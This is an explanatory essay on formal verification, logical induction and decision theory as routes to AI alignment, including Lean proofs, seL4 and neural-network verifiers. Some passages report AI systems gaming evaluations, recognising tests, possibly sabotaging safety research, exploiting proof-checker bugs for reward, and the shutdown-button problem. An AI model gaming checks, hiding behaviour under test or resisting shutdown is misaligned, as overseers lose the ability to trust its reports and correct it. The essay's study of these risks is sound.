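# Formal verification and logical induction as approaches to AI alignment

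## Three mathematical routes to aligned AI

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Most alignment researchers train systems, test how they behave and correct the faults they find. A smaller group has pursued three mathematical approaches. In formal verification, engineers use machine-checked proofs to show that a system meets a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. Logical induction is a theory of rational belief about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The third approach studies decision procedures, which are programs that have to choose well while reasoning about themselves, their successors and other programs.

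Alignment is hard largely because of the gap between an instruction and the intention behind it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines the problem as creating agents that behave as the user intends, and its examples of failure include agents that exploit a bug in their simulated environment. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, imagine a far more capable system that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects while trying to cure cancer. In their view, a system able to work out what its operators meant could still fail in this way, just as people use contraceptives even though they know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction. Designers therefore have to make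 the system act on the intention as well as understand it.

### Why look for a proof

A proof covers every case its statement covers, including cases no one has tested. For example, the formula $n^2+n+41$ gives a prime number for every integer $n$ from 0 to 39 but fails at $n=40$, where it gives 1681, or 41 × 41. Someone who had tested only the first forty values would have had decent grounds for trusting the formula.

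Soares and Fallenstein take an example from Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who in 2002 described an evolutionary algorithm tasked with making an oscillator. The algorithm turned tracks on the motherboard into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. The device would have passed a bench test, but it would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers. Soares and Fallenstein argue that when mistakes could be catastrophic, extensive testing and an intuition that good behaviour will carry over are not enough, and that designers also need a formal understanding of why the system should behave well in use.

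The radio also shows a limit of proofs. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the algorithm would not have found its trick on a simulated circuit board with only the features that seemed relevant. A theorem about that simulated board could have been correct and still have missed the radio. Checking that a proof is valid doesn't establish that its mathematics describes the physical surroundings. The second question is harder, and much of the argument over verifying AI is about it.

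Current AI systems may also recognise when they are being tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined whether models would sabotage safety research. Models did little better than chance when asked to distinguish records of real use from records of standard tasks run in the institute's test software. However, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could distinguish the sabotage tests from real use, presumably because of the tests' content. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls AI behaviour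 that undermines control a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and includes specification and verification among its research areas. A proof about a system holds whether or not the system recognises a test, which would be a large advantage if anyone could get such a proof for a trained model.

The announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) gives another reason for seeking proofs, which concerns AI systems that rewrite their own code. Suppose that each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster through a thousand rewrites is $0.999^{1000}$, about 37%. Average scores on test problems give little protection against risks that accumulate like this. Provided that the axioms are true, a chain of proofs has no separate risk at each step, though false axioms could make every step fail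 together. According to the same announcement, the model is very far from how a realistic AI would work. Its defense of the exercise is an analogy with chess: a person who cannot say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the game, and will not manage to build a player with limited power either.

### Theories, proofs and running time

A proof in this setting is a derivation within a formal theory, which is narrower than a convincing argument. A formal theory consists of an exactly defined language, axioms (the sentences it starts from), and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Under its axioms, zero is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, and addition and multiplication follow their usual rules. There is also an induction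 axiom for each property the language can express: if zero has the property, and $n+1$ has it whenever $n$ does, then every number has it.

A proof in such a theory is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. A computer can check a proof, even one that took centuries to find, because each line can be checked mechanically. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write proofs and the software checks them step by step. Users have to trust only the kernel, the small part of the software that does the checking.

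Peano arithmetic can express claims about software because numbers can encode programs and the steps of their execution. For example, the claim that a certain program outputs 0 on input 7 becomes a sentence of arithmetic, which the theory may prove or refute. But Kurt Gödel showed that if the theory is consistent, there are sentences that it neither proves nor refutes.

A function is computable if some program gives the right answer for every input after finitely many steps, with no limit on how many. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly $n^2$ steps, or about 10,000 for hundred-digit numbers. Trying every setting of $n$ switches takes $2^n$ steps, which is more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred switches. Theorists use polynomial time as a stand-in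 for "feasible", although it includes running times such as $n^{100}$ that are too long to be practical.

### Uncertainty about the world and about consequences

A program can print the theorems of Peano arithmetic one by one, but someone waiting for a particular sentence has no general way to know when it will appear, or whether it ever will, and may have to act before finding out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate this problem in *Logical Induction* with an observer who knows what program a computer is running but may be unsure of its output. If the output depends on a coin toss she has not seen, her uncertainty is empirical, and she has to look at the coin to resolve it. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and she has not done the calculation, her uncertainty is logical, and she could resolve it by thinking for longer, without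 any new observation.

Standard probability theory can handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. It requires that if $A$ implies $B$, then $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$. Let $B$ be the claim that the digit is a 7, and suppose $B$ is true. Then $B$ follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a reasoner who obeys the law must be at least as sure of $B$ as of 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person who has not computed the digit would instead give $B$ a probability near 10%. In effect, the theory describes only reasoners who know every consequence of what they know.

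Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this flaw back to at least I. J. Good in 1950. Later proposals let the reasoner break the law until she has proved the implication. This removes the contradiction, but she needs guidance on what probability to assign only before she has the proof, and these proposals provide none for that period.

### The programmes and how they connect

In formal verification, engineers write a specification, for instance that a program never writes outside its own memory, and prove that the code meets it on every input. The interesting specifications for an AI system concern its effects on people and surroundings, so the proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs produce those effects. Soares and Fallenstein thought in 2014 that existing techniques could ensure that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement,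 but that an artificial general running an entire war would be a different problem altogether, because it would have far more room to invent strategies that nobody foresaw.

Logical induction deals with claims that have not yet been proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues give a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises the probabilities as a slow theorem prover produces results. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices, and no polynomial-time trading strategy can exploit them for unlimited profit at limited risk. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources, its guarantees hold in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect, and it makes no decisions.

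Research on decision procedures starts from the fact that a deterministic program will take exactly one action, yet to choose well it has to compare what would happen under the others. A claim about what would follow if a program gave an output it does not in fact give is called a logical counterfactual, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of these. They matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Standard causal reasoning holds the opponent's move fixed and recommends defecting. But if the opponent is an exact copy of the program, both will make the same move, so they will get either 2 each or 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein ask how far this reasoning extends, for example to an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another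 programming language or matches the program's choice only 98% of the time.

A hypothetical agent that takes an action only after proving it acceptable needs all of this work. It needs a specification of what counts as acceptable, or it has nothing to prove. If it can build a more capable successor, it has to trust that successor without predicting its exact moves, since a parent that could predict them would already be as capable. The agent cannot establish this trust by proving that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent theory of the relevant kind cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. The agent also needs probabilities for unproved claims, because it won't find proofs in time for most practical questions. Finally, it needs a rule for choosing actions based on those probabilities, which involves logical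 counterfactuals.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) extend the question of successors to people. They say one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. When the first agent is a human and the second is an AI system, the question becomes when people can justifiably trust the AI system's decisions, which is a version of the alignment problem. They add that such theorems are still a long way from yielding significant practical advice.

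Nobody involved expected real AI systems to act only on proofs. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, a reply to reviewers whom the grant-maker had asked to assess MIRI's papers, Soares (2016) wrote that building AI systems out of theorem provers is "in no way the goal". Logic was the best tool available for stating claims about what programs do. One reviewer doubted that the obstacles would matter for systems that rely on rules of thumb. Soares answered that a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either. His answer has some force, but it assumes that a trained system's rules of thumb approximate some ideal method, which his critics could reasonably dispute.

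### MIRI's list of problems

MIRI released its agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, on 23 December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) names six supporting papers. MIRI later retitled the agenda for a 2017 Springer anthology to distinguish it from a newer agenda on machine learning. The new title began with "Agent Foundations", which is now a name for research that studies idealised reasoners and decision-makers mathematically in order to understand advanced AI.

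The agenda covers how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to keep the agent cooperative while its programmers fix their mistakes. Research on reliability includes logical uncertainty, decision theory, trust in successors, and world models for an agent that is itself part of the world. For example, suppose the agent's goal is to produce diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms. If it models the world in terms of quantum physics, the goal is undefined until something identifies the atoms in that model. For specifying goals, the agenda proposes that the system learn values from examples, and describes how this could go wrong: a training set full of happy people might teach it to build simple animatronic figures that mimic happiness. The deliberately small test problem in the work on correction was to design an agent that shuts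 down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the pressing.

Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that were open to immediate progress, uncrowded, specific to alignment and unsafe to hand over to AI systems. They called formal verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs but left it out, mainly because an active community already worked on it. That community came from software engineering and had developed around needs unrelated to superintelligence. They cite American and British defence documents of 1985 and 1991 for the use of formal logic where reliability matters most, as in autopilot software. MIRI nevertheless supported work on self-reference in HOL, a proof assistant, and Soares described the aim as nudging verification researchers towards tools for systems that adapt.

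Progress on the list was uneven. For logical uncertainty, MIRI's researchers wanted probabilities that respect known logical relations, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1, and that also follow observed regularities, such as the even spread of the digits of π. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that they could achieve each property alone but found it difficult to achieve both at once. Logical induction achieved both in September 2016. In July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) had already assigned about half of the institute's future research time to the machine-learning agenda, and the institute later changed strategy altogether.

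### Neglect and the choice of work

Two of the tests Soares and Fallenstein applied in 2014 still matter in practice to anyone deciding what to fund or work on. Their test of crowding asks how neglected a problem is, meaning how few people and how little money it gets relative to what it could usefully absorb. Their judgement that verification had plenty of researchers and logical uncertainty had few is weak evidence about the situation in 2026. They also treated verification as a single field, although proving things about ordinary software and about AI systems may attract very different numbers of people.

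Soares and Fallenstein's test of delegation bears on how mathematicians should weigh theoretical work against practical projects. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs at research level, so proving a stated theorem is starting to take less human work, but choosing the right theorem to state is a separate problem. Soares and Fallenstein warned against delegating a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. With probability theory, they wrote, people could ask a machine for better approximations of an ideal reasoner. Before probability theory existed, people could have asked only for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have had far more trouble judging the answers.

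## What a machine-checked proof establishes about software

A machine-checked proof shows that one program, on one mathematical model of a computer, meets one specification. The program can still fail if the specification is wrong or the model is incomplete. A routine that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order is a small enough example to show the program, the model and the specification in full.

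### Proving a sorting routine correct

Suppose an engineer specifies only that a sorting program's output $b_1, \dots, b_m$ is in order, meaning that $b_i \le b_{i+1}$ for every $i$ from 1 to $m-1$. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A proof that the program meets the specification would be valid even though the program is useless. The engineer must therefore also specify that the output rearranges the input, so that each number occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input. If she required only that the same numbers appear, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

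With both conditions, each list of numbers has exactly one correct output, but the specification doesn't cover speed. A program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the sorted one would satisfy it, and could need more than $10^{18}$ attempts for twenty numbers. If the items are staff records sorted by surname, the specification also allows two Smiths to appear in either order, which matters if somebody had already arranged the records by date of joining.

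Now take an actual program, insertion sort. Given an empty list, it returns the empty list. Given a list that starts with $x$, it sorts the rest and then puts $x$ just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof has two steps:

- Inserting $x$ into an ordered list gives an ordered list with the same numbers plus $x$, since everything before the insertion point is smaller than $x$ and everything after it is at least $x$.
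- The program handles the empty list correctly. If it handles every list of length $n$ correctly, then given $n+1$ numbers it sorts the last $n$ correctly and, by the previous step, inserts the remaining one correctly. By induction it sorts lists of every length.

Engineers who use Lean usually call tactics, small programs that search for the logical steps of a proof, instead of writing out each step themselves. Lean then assembles a complete formal proof for the kernel to check. Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean*, a set of notes on an MIT lecture, that the proof can come from an untrusted source. The kernel examines only the finished proof, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote it. A model that gets nine proofs in ten wrong can still be useful, because the kernel rejects the incorrect ones.

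### What the engineer still has to trust

The proof about insertion sort assumes that numbers can grow without limit, but a processor stores them in a fixed number of bits. The program also depends on a compiler, which turns it into machine instructions, and a runtime, the support code that handles jobs such as reserving memory. Unless someone has verified these too, the engineer has to trust them, along with the hardware.

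*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes an experiment on lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so it could not serve as the whole specification. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then told the agent to find faults. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the code 105 million times on deliberately awkward inputs.

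The agent found no memory errors in the application code, but it crashed the archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. It used a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes, and the program tried to reserve that much memory. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's own runtime. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $n + 24$, but if $n$ is $2^{64}-1$, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then reads its data into a 23-byte space. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, so it threatened any Lean program that stored data this way, however thoroughly verified.

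The clean result for the application code is impressive, but not all of it is due to the proofs. In its own review, Claude attributed the result to Lean's type system, which prevents many memory errors even in programs with no proofs.

### The seL4 kernel and DARPA's helicopter

Before AI systems could write proofs, verifying software of real use took years of expert work. The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, that seL4's C code can do only what an abstract specification allows. The proof was about 200,000 lines long for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. It took about 20 person-years, of which roughly 11 went on seL4 itself and the rest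 on tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled machine code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The need to trust the hardware was harder to remove. In January 2018 researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks, which recover secrets from timing differences that arise when processors run instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. A proof cannot rule out such an attack if its model of the processor omits timing.

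DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried these methods on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards describe it in *The HACMS Program* (2017). One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer and generated other components with tools designed to exclude common security faults. They left an unverified Linux system in a partition that seL4 kept separate from everything else. DARPA then gave a red team, a group of experts playing the attackers, six weeks and access to the Linux partition. Red teams had easily taken over the unprotected vehicles at the start of the programme, but this one could not break out of the partition or disrupt the flight.

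Six weeks of failed attacks are only a test, and a better-funded attacker might have found a flaw, but the result is what we would expect from the proof. The arrangement is relevant to AI because the engineers verified the barrier around Linux instead of trying to verify Linux itself, which would have been hopeless.

### Proofs that run to millions of lines

AI systems have since made proofs far easier to write. According to the *About* page of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, and Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold a year later, both using Lean. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its system had proved nine research problems posed by Paul Erdős, without human help. In September Anthropic announced a Lean formalisation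 of Fermat's Last Theorem.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by the company's figures, finding the solution took 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took 17 more. On 6 October OpenAI released another 722 papers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of their main results came with Lean proofs. The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and it later revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to hold up but worries about the results without Lean proofs.

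The largest claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. He said the proof, if printed, would be far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof, which builds on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

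Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities certified both the proof and the statement it proves. To check the proof, they ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, on an inert export so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere. All 175,187 modules compiled without error. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to Sutherland's log, as summarised in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). On 22 November Lean's official kernel was still rechecking the full export, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), though it had already accepted the modules one by one.

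Two comparison tools confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib's contributors wrote that definition well before he had a proof, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes their work. The hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. Any number theorist can check in a few minutes that this is the right claim, and the software can check the proof's 17 million lines. Few pieces of software have a specification this short or this widely agreed on.

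The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Axiom Math, a startup, announced in November that its AI agents had formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been building since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines of Lean. That is 80 times the length of the seL4 proof, although lines are a poor measure of difficulty, and AI systems may well write more than they need. Axiom's specification problem is also larger than Alpöge's. The kernel can confirm that each theorem follows from the definitions, but someone still has to compare thousands of definitions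 and theorems with the originals.

### How the checking has failed

The Lean kernel had two serious bugs in July 2026. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July describe one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program running alongside the kernel make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The bug did little practical damage because such a program could already cheat in cruder ways, and Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for suspect proofs, was not affected.

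The other bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited an error in how the kernel handled one kind of definition, and they pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a formal report on 28 July. Lean's notes (2026) on that fix add that Comparator did not stop the attack. An independent checker, nanoda, did not share the bug, but Kumar had found a separate bug in nanoda and written a proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted.

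A fault outside the kernel can also produce a false result. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean had marked as checked. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the fault to a function that extracts parts of text strings, in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs too. An honest mathematician is unlikely to hit one by accident, since these attacks depended on carefully constructed inputs. That may not hold for an AI system trained to get proofs accepted, because exploiting a bug in the checker would also earn the reward. Using several independent kernels makes such exploits much harder, though Kumar's proof shows that two may not be enough.

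In other cases the proof was apparently sound, but people claimed more for it than it established. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. In October OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists mathematically. The mathematician Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the released code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes unless it comes with further properties. If he is right, no kernel could have caught the discrepancy, because a kernel checks the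 code and not what the announcement says about it.

### From mathematics to code

AI systems have less of a record on software. The clearest figure comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis. Yao gave language models 423 formal specifications in Lean and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% with up to 50 model calls per task, access to error messages and the ability to search Mathlib. Bursuc and colleagues, who built the larger benchmark from which Yao drew his tasks, had reported 27% in Lean in September 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, and much of the gain appears to come from the way Yao ran the models. When he used a method closer to the original and no extended reasoning, American companies' models did about as well as before.

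Yao supplied every specification, though writing them is the part of the job that people would find hardest in practice. He concludes that the field needs harder benchmarks taken from modern code. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* describes startups, including &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, that hope to verify in hours or days what takes experts years. Metz notes that code is messier than mathematics and harder to train AI systems on, and that someone must first define how an application should behave.

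Verification has gone furthest where such a definition already existed. Cryptographic algorithms have published standards, and Microsoft reported in July 2026 that it had verified production algorithms in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. The developers of SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, say they have verified its core in Lean against the official specification of the RISC-V processor design. The Ethereum Foundation says even a weaker theorem with extra assumptions would help, because security staff could concentrate on what the theorem doesn't cover.

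### Writing down what people want

Most software has no official standard to copy. Different users who ask for a program that "cleans up" their inbox would mean different things. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that turning such informal requests into specifications a machine can check is now the key problem in making AI-written code reliable. The problem is old, but AI systems make it more pressing because they produce so much code that nobody has compared with what the user wanted.

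Producing proofs quickly also removes a safeguard. The seL4 team worked with its specification for years, and people who struggle to prove something tend to discover that they have stated it badly. Users of an AI system that can produce a program and proof within minutes get no such warning. If the specification requires only that the output be "in order", the system could supply a program that always returns the empty list, and it would pass. If the same system also writes the specification, then the program, specification and proof may all agree with each other and still be unrelated to what the user wanted.

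Lahiri sees checking the specification itself as the central bottleneck, since only the user can say whether it is right. He suggests partial remedies, such as using tests and short questions to the user to measure how good a specification is. In the sorting example, a test could use the input 3, 1, 2, whose correct output is 1, 2, 3. A specification that requires only that the output be in order accepts the correct answer, but it also accepts 1, 1, 1 and the empty list, so anyone who tries a few wrong answers will see that it is too weak. This method works when people can recognise a wrong answer. It helps much less with specifying an AI system's acceptable effects on the world, which is an aim of the guaranteed safe AI proposal backed by Britain's research agency ARIA.

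### Securing the system around a model

For alignment, the most immediate use of verified software is to confine an untrusted component behind a verified barrier, as DARPA tried on the helicopter. Around an AI model, the barrier could include the operating system that isolates it, the code that controls which files and networks it may reach, and the cryptography that protects its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Some of these pieces already exist, including seL4, SymCrypt and a 2024 Lean verification of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules.

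Security specialists rate this work fairly highly. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research to rank priorities for AI security. Formal verification of security properties came ninth, and the main example was preventing a model from copying data out without permission. The paper declares a conflict of interest because one author co-founded a company that could profit from this recommendation. Better information-sharing about incidents and tighter permissions for AI agents both ranked higher, though verified code could help with permissions.

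Such a barrier limits what a misaligned model can do without making it aligned. Suppose engineers prove that a coding agent can write only to one folder. The agent can still put a subtle weakness into the code it writes there, or mislead the person who reviews it. Engineers could go further and prove that the software running the model performs every multiplication of its weights correctly, but the same proof would hold if the model were deceptive.

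## Proofs about neural networks

To prove anything about a model's outputs, engineers have to reason about its weights. A trained network is in some ways easier to analyse than ordinary software. A typical image classifier is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, without loops or memory management. But nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a cat, so engineers can't formally specify the property they would most like to prove. Researchers usually prove the weaker property that small changes to a particular input do not change the answer.

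### Local robustness

Suppose a network takes a list of numbers $x$ and gives each class $j$ a score $f_j(x)$, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Let $c$ be its answer on the input $x_0$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

$$f_c(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for every } j \neq c \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon.$$

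Class $c$ must keep the highest score even if every number in the input changes at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$. Photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, consist of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible levels each. If every number may change by at most one level, the neighbourhood of a single photograph can hold $3^{3072}$ images, a number with 1,466 digits, which is far too many to test individually.

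A robust network can still give wrong answers, because robustness requires only that the answer stay the same when the input changes slightly. It also uses a crude measure of similarity. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left may change many pixel values by far more than $\varepsilon$, although a person would hardly notice. Verifiers can check other properties of the form "for every $x$ in a set $X$, the output lies in a set $Y$", but an engineer has to define both sets exactly.

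### Bounding and splitting

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between −0.1 and 0.1. This is the neighbourhood of radius 0.1 around the point (1, 0). The network has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

The ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose $y$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class, and an engineer wants to prove that $y > 0.7$.

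The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper bound on each value through the network. Since $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so does $h_1$. Since $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.2. The method therefore gives $y \ge 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, which is too weak. The bound is loose because the method ignores that both units depend on the same input. In fact, $h_1$ is 0.8 only when $x_1 = 0.9$, and $h_2$ is 0.2 only when $x_1 = 1.1$, so they cannot take these values together.

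Better tools keep track of this by bounding each unit with straight lines. Between −0.2 and 0.2, $\max(0, z)$ never exceeds $0.5z + 0.1$. Substituting this for $h_2$ gives

$$y \ \ge\ (x_1 - x_2) - 0.5(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.1 \ =\ 0.5x_1 - 1.5x_2 + 0.4 \ \ge\ 0.7.$$

That only just misses, since the engineer needs $y$ to be strictly greater than 0.7. To finish the proof, the verifier splits the problem according to the sign of $x_1 + x_2 - 1$:

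- If it is zero or negative, then $h_2 = 0$, so $y = x_1 - x_2 \ge 0.8$.
- If it is positive, then $y = (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 1) = 1 - 2x_2 \ge 0.8$.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, so $y \ge 0.8$ for all of them. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, stops if they prove the property, and otherwise splits on an undecided unit and repeats the process on each half. It didn't need to split on $h_1$, whose input is always positive. But a network with 50 undecided units could require $2^{50}$ cases, or more than $10^{15}$.

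Cleverer splitting probably cannot remove this problem. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, because a network can encode any 3-SAT puzzle. Solving one means deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\max(0,\ c - a - b)$ equals 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of one such unit per clause is the number of failed clauses, and two more units per variable let the specification exclude values strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the sum can reach 0 could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, and most theorists believe there is none.

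The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and many real ones are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports tests of 13 tools on 100 encoded puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four of the tools solved every puzzle.

### What current verifiers can do

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, and a tool solved a problem by finding either a proof or a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months using Claude Code. The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

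| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Advice meets set conditions across a range of flight states | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes to the whole image | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
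| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives a change of 1/255 in every number | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The original verification runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve every ACAS Xu problem within two minutes. The winner's overall 94% is somewhat flattering, because nearly a third of the problems concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91%. The entrants also voted on which benchmarks the main track would include.

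The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the winner did far better on it. Transformers, the design behind current language models, multiply varying quantities by each other, which makes bounds loosen quickly. The ones tested had only two or three layers, and the benchmark's designers had simplified them to make verification feasible. It is doubtful that one tool, ACT, proved all 200 transformer problems, as it reported. The designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so false reports of success would rarely be caught, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere.

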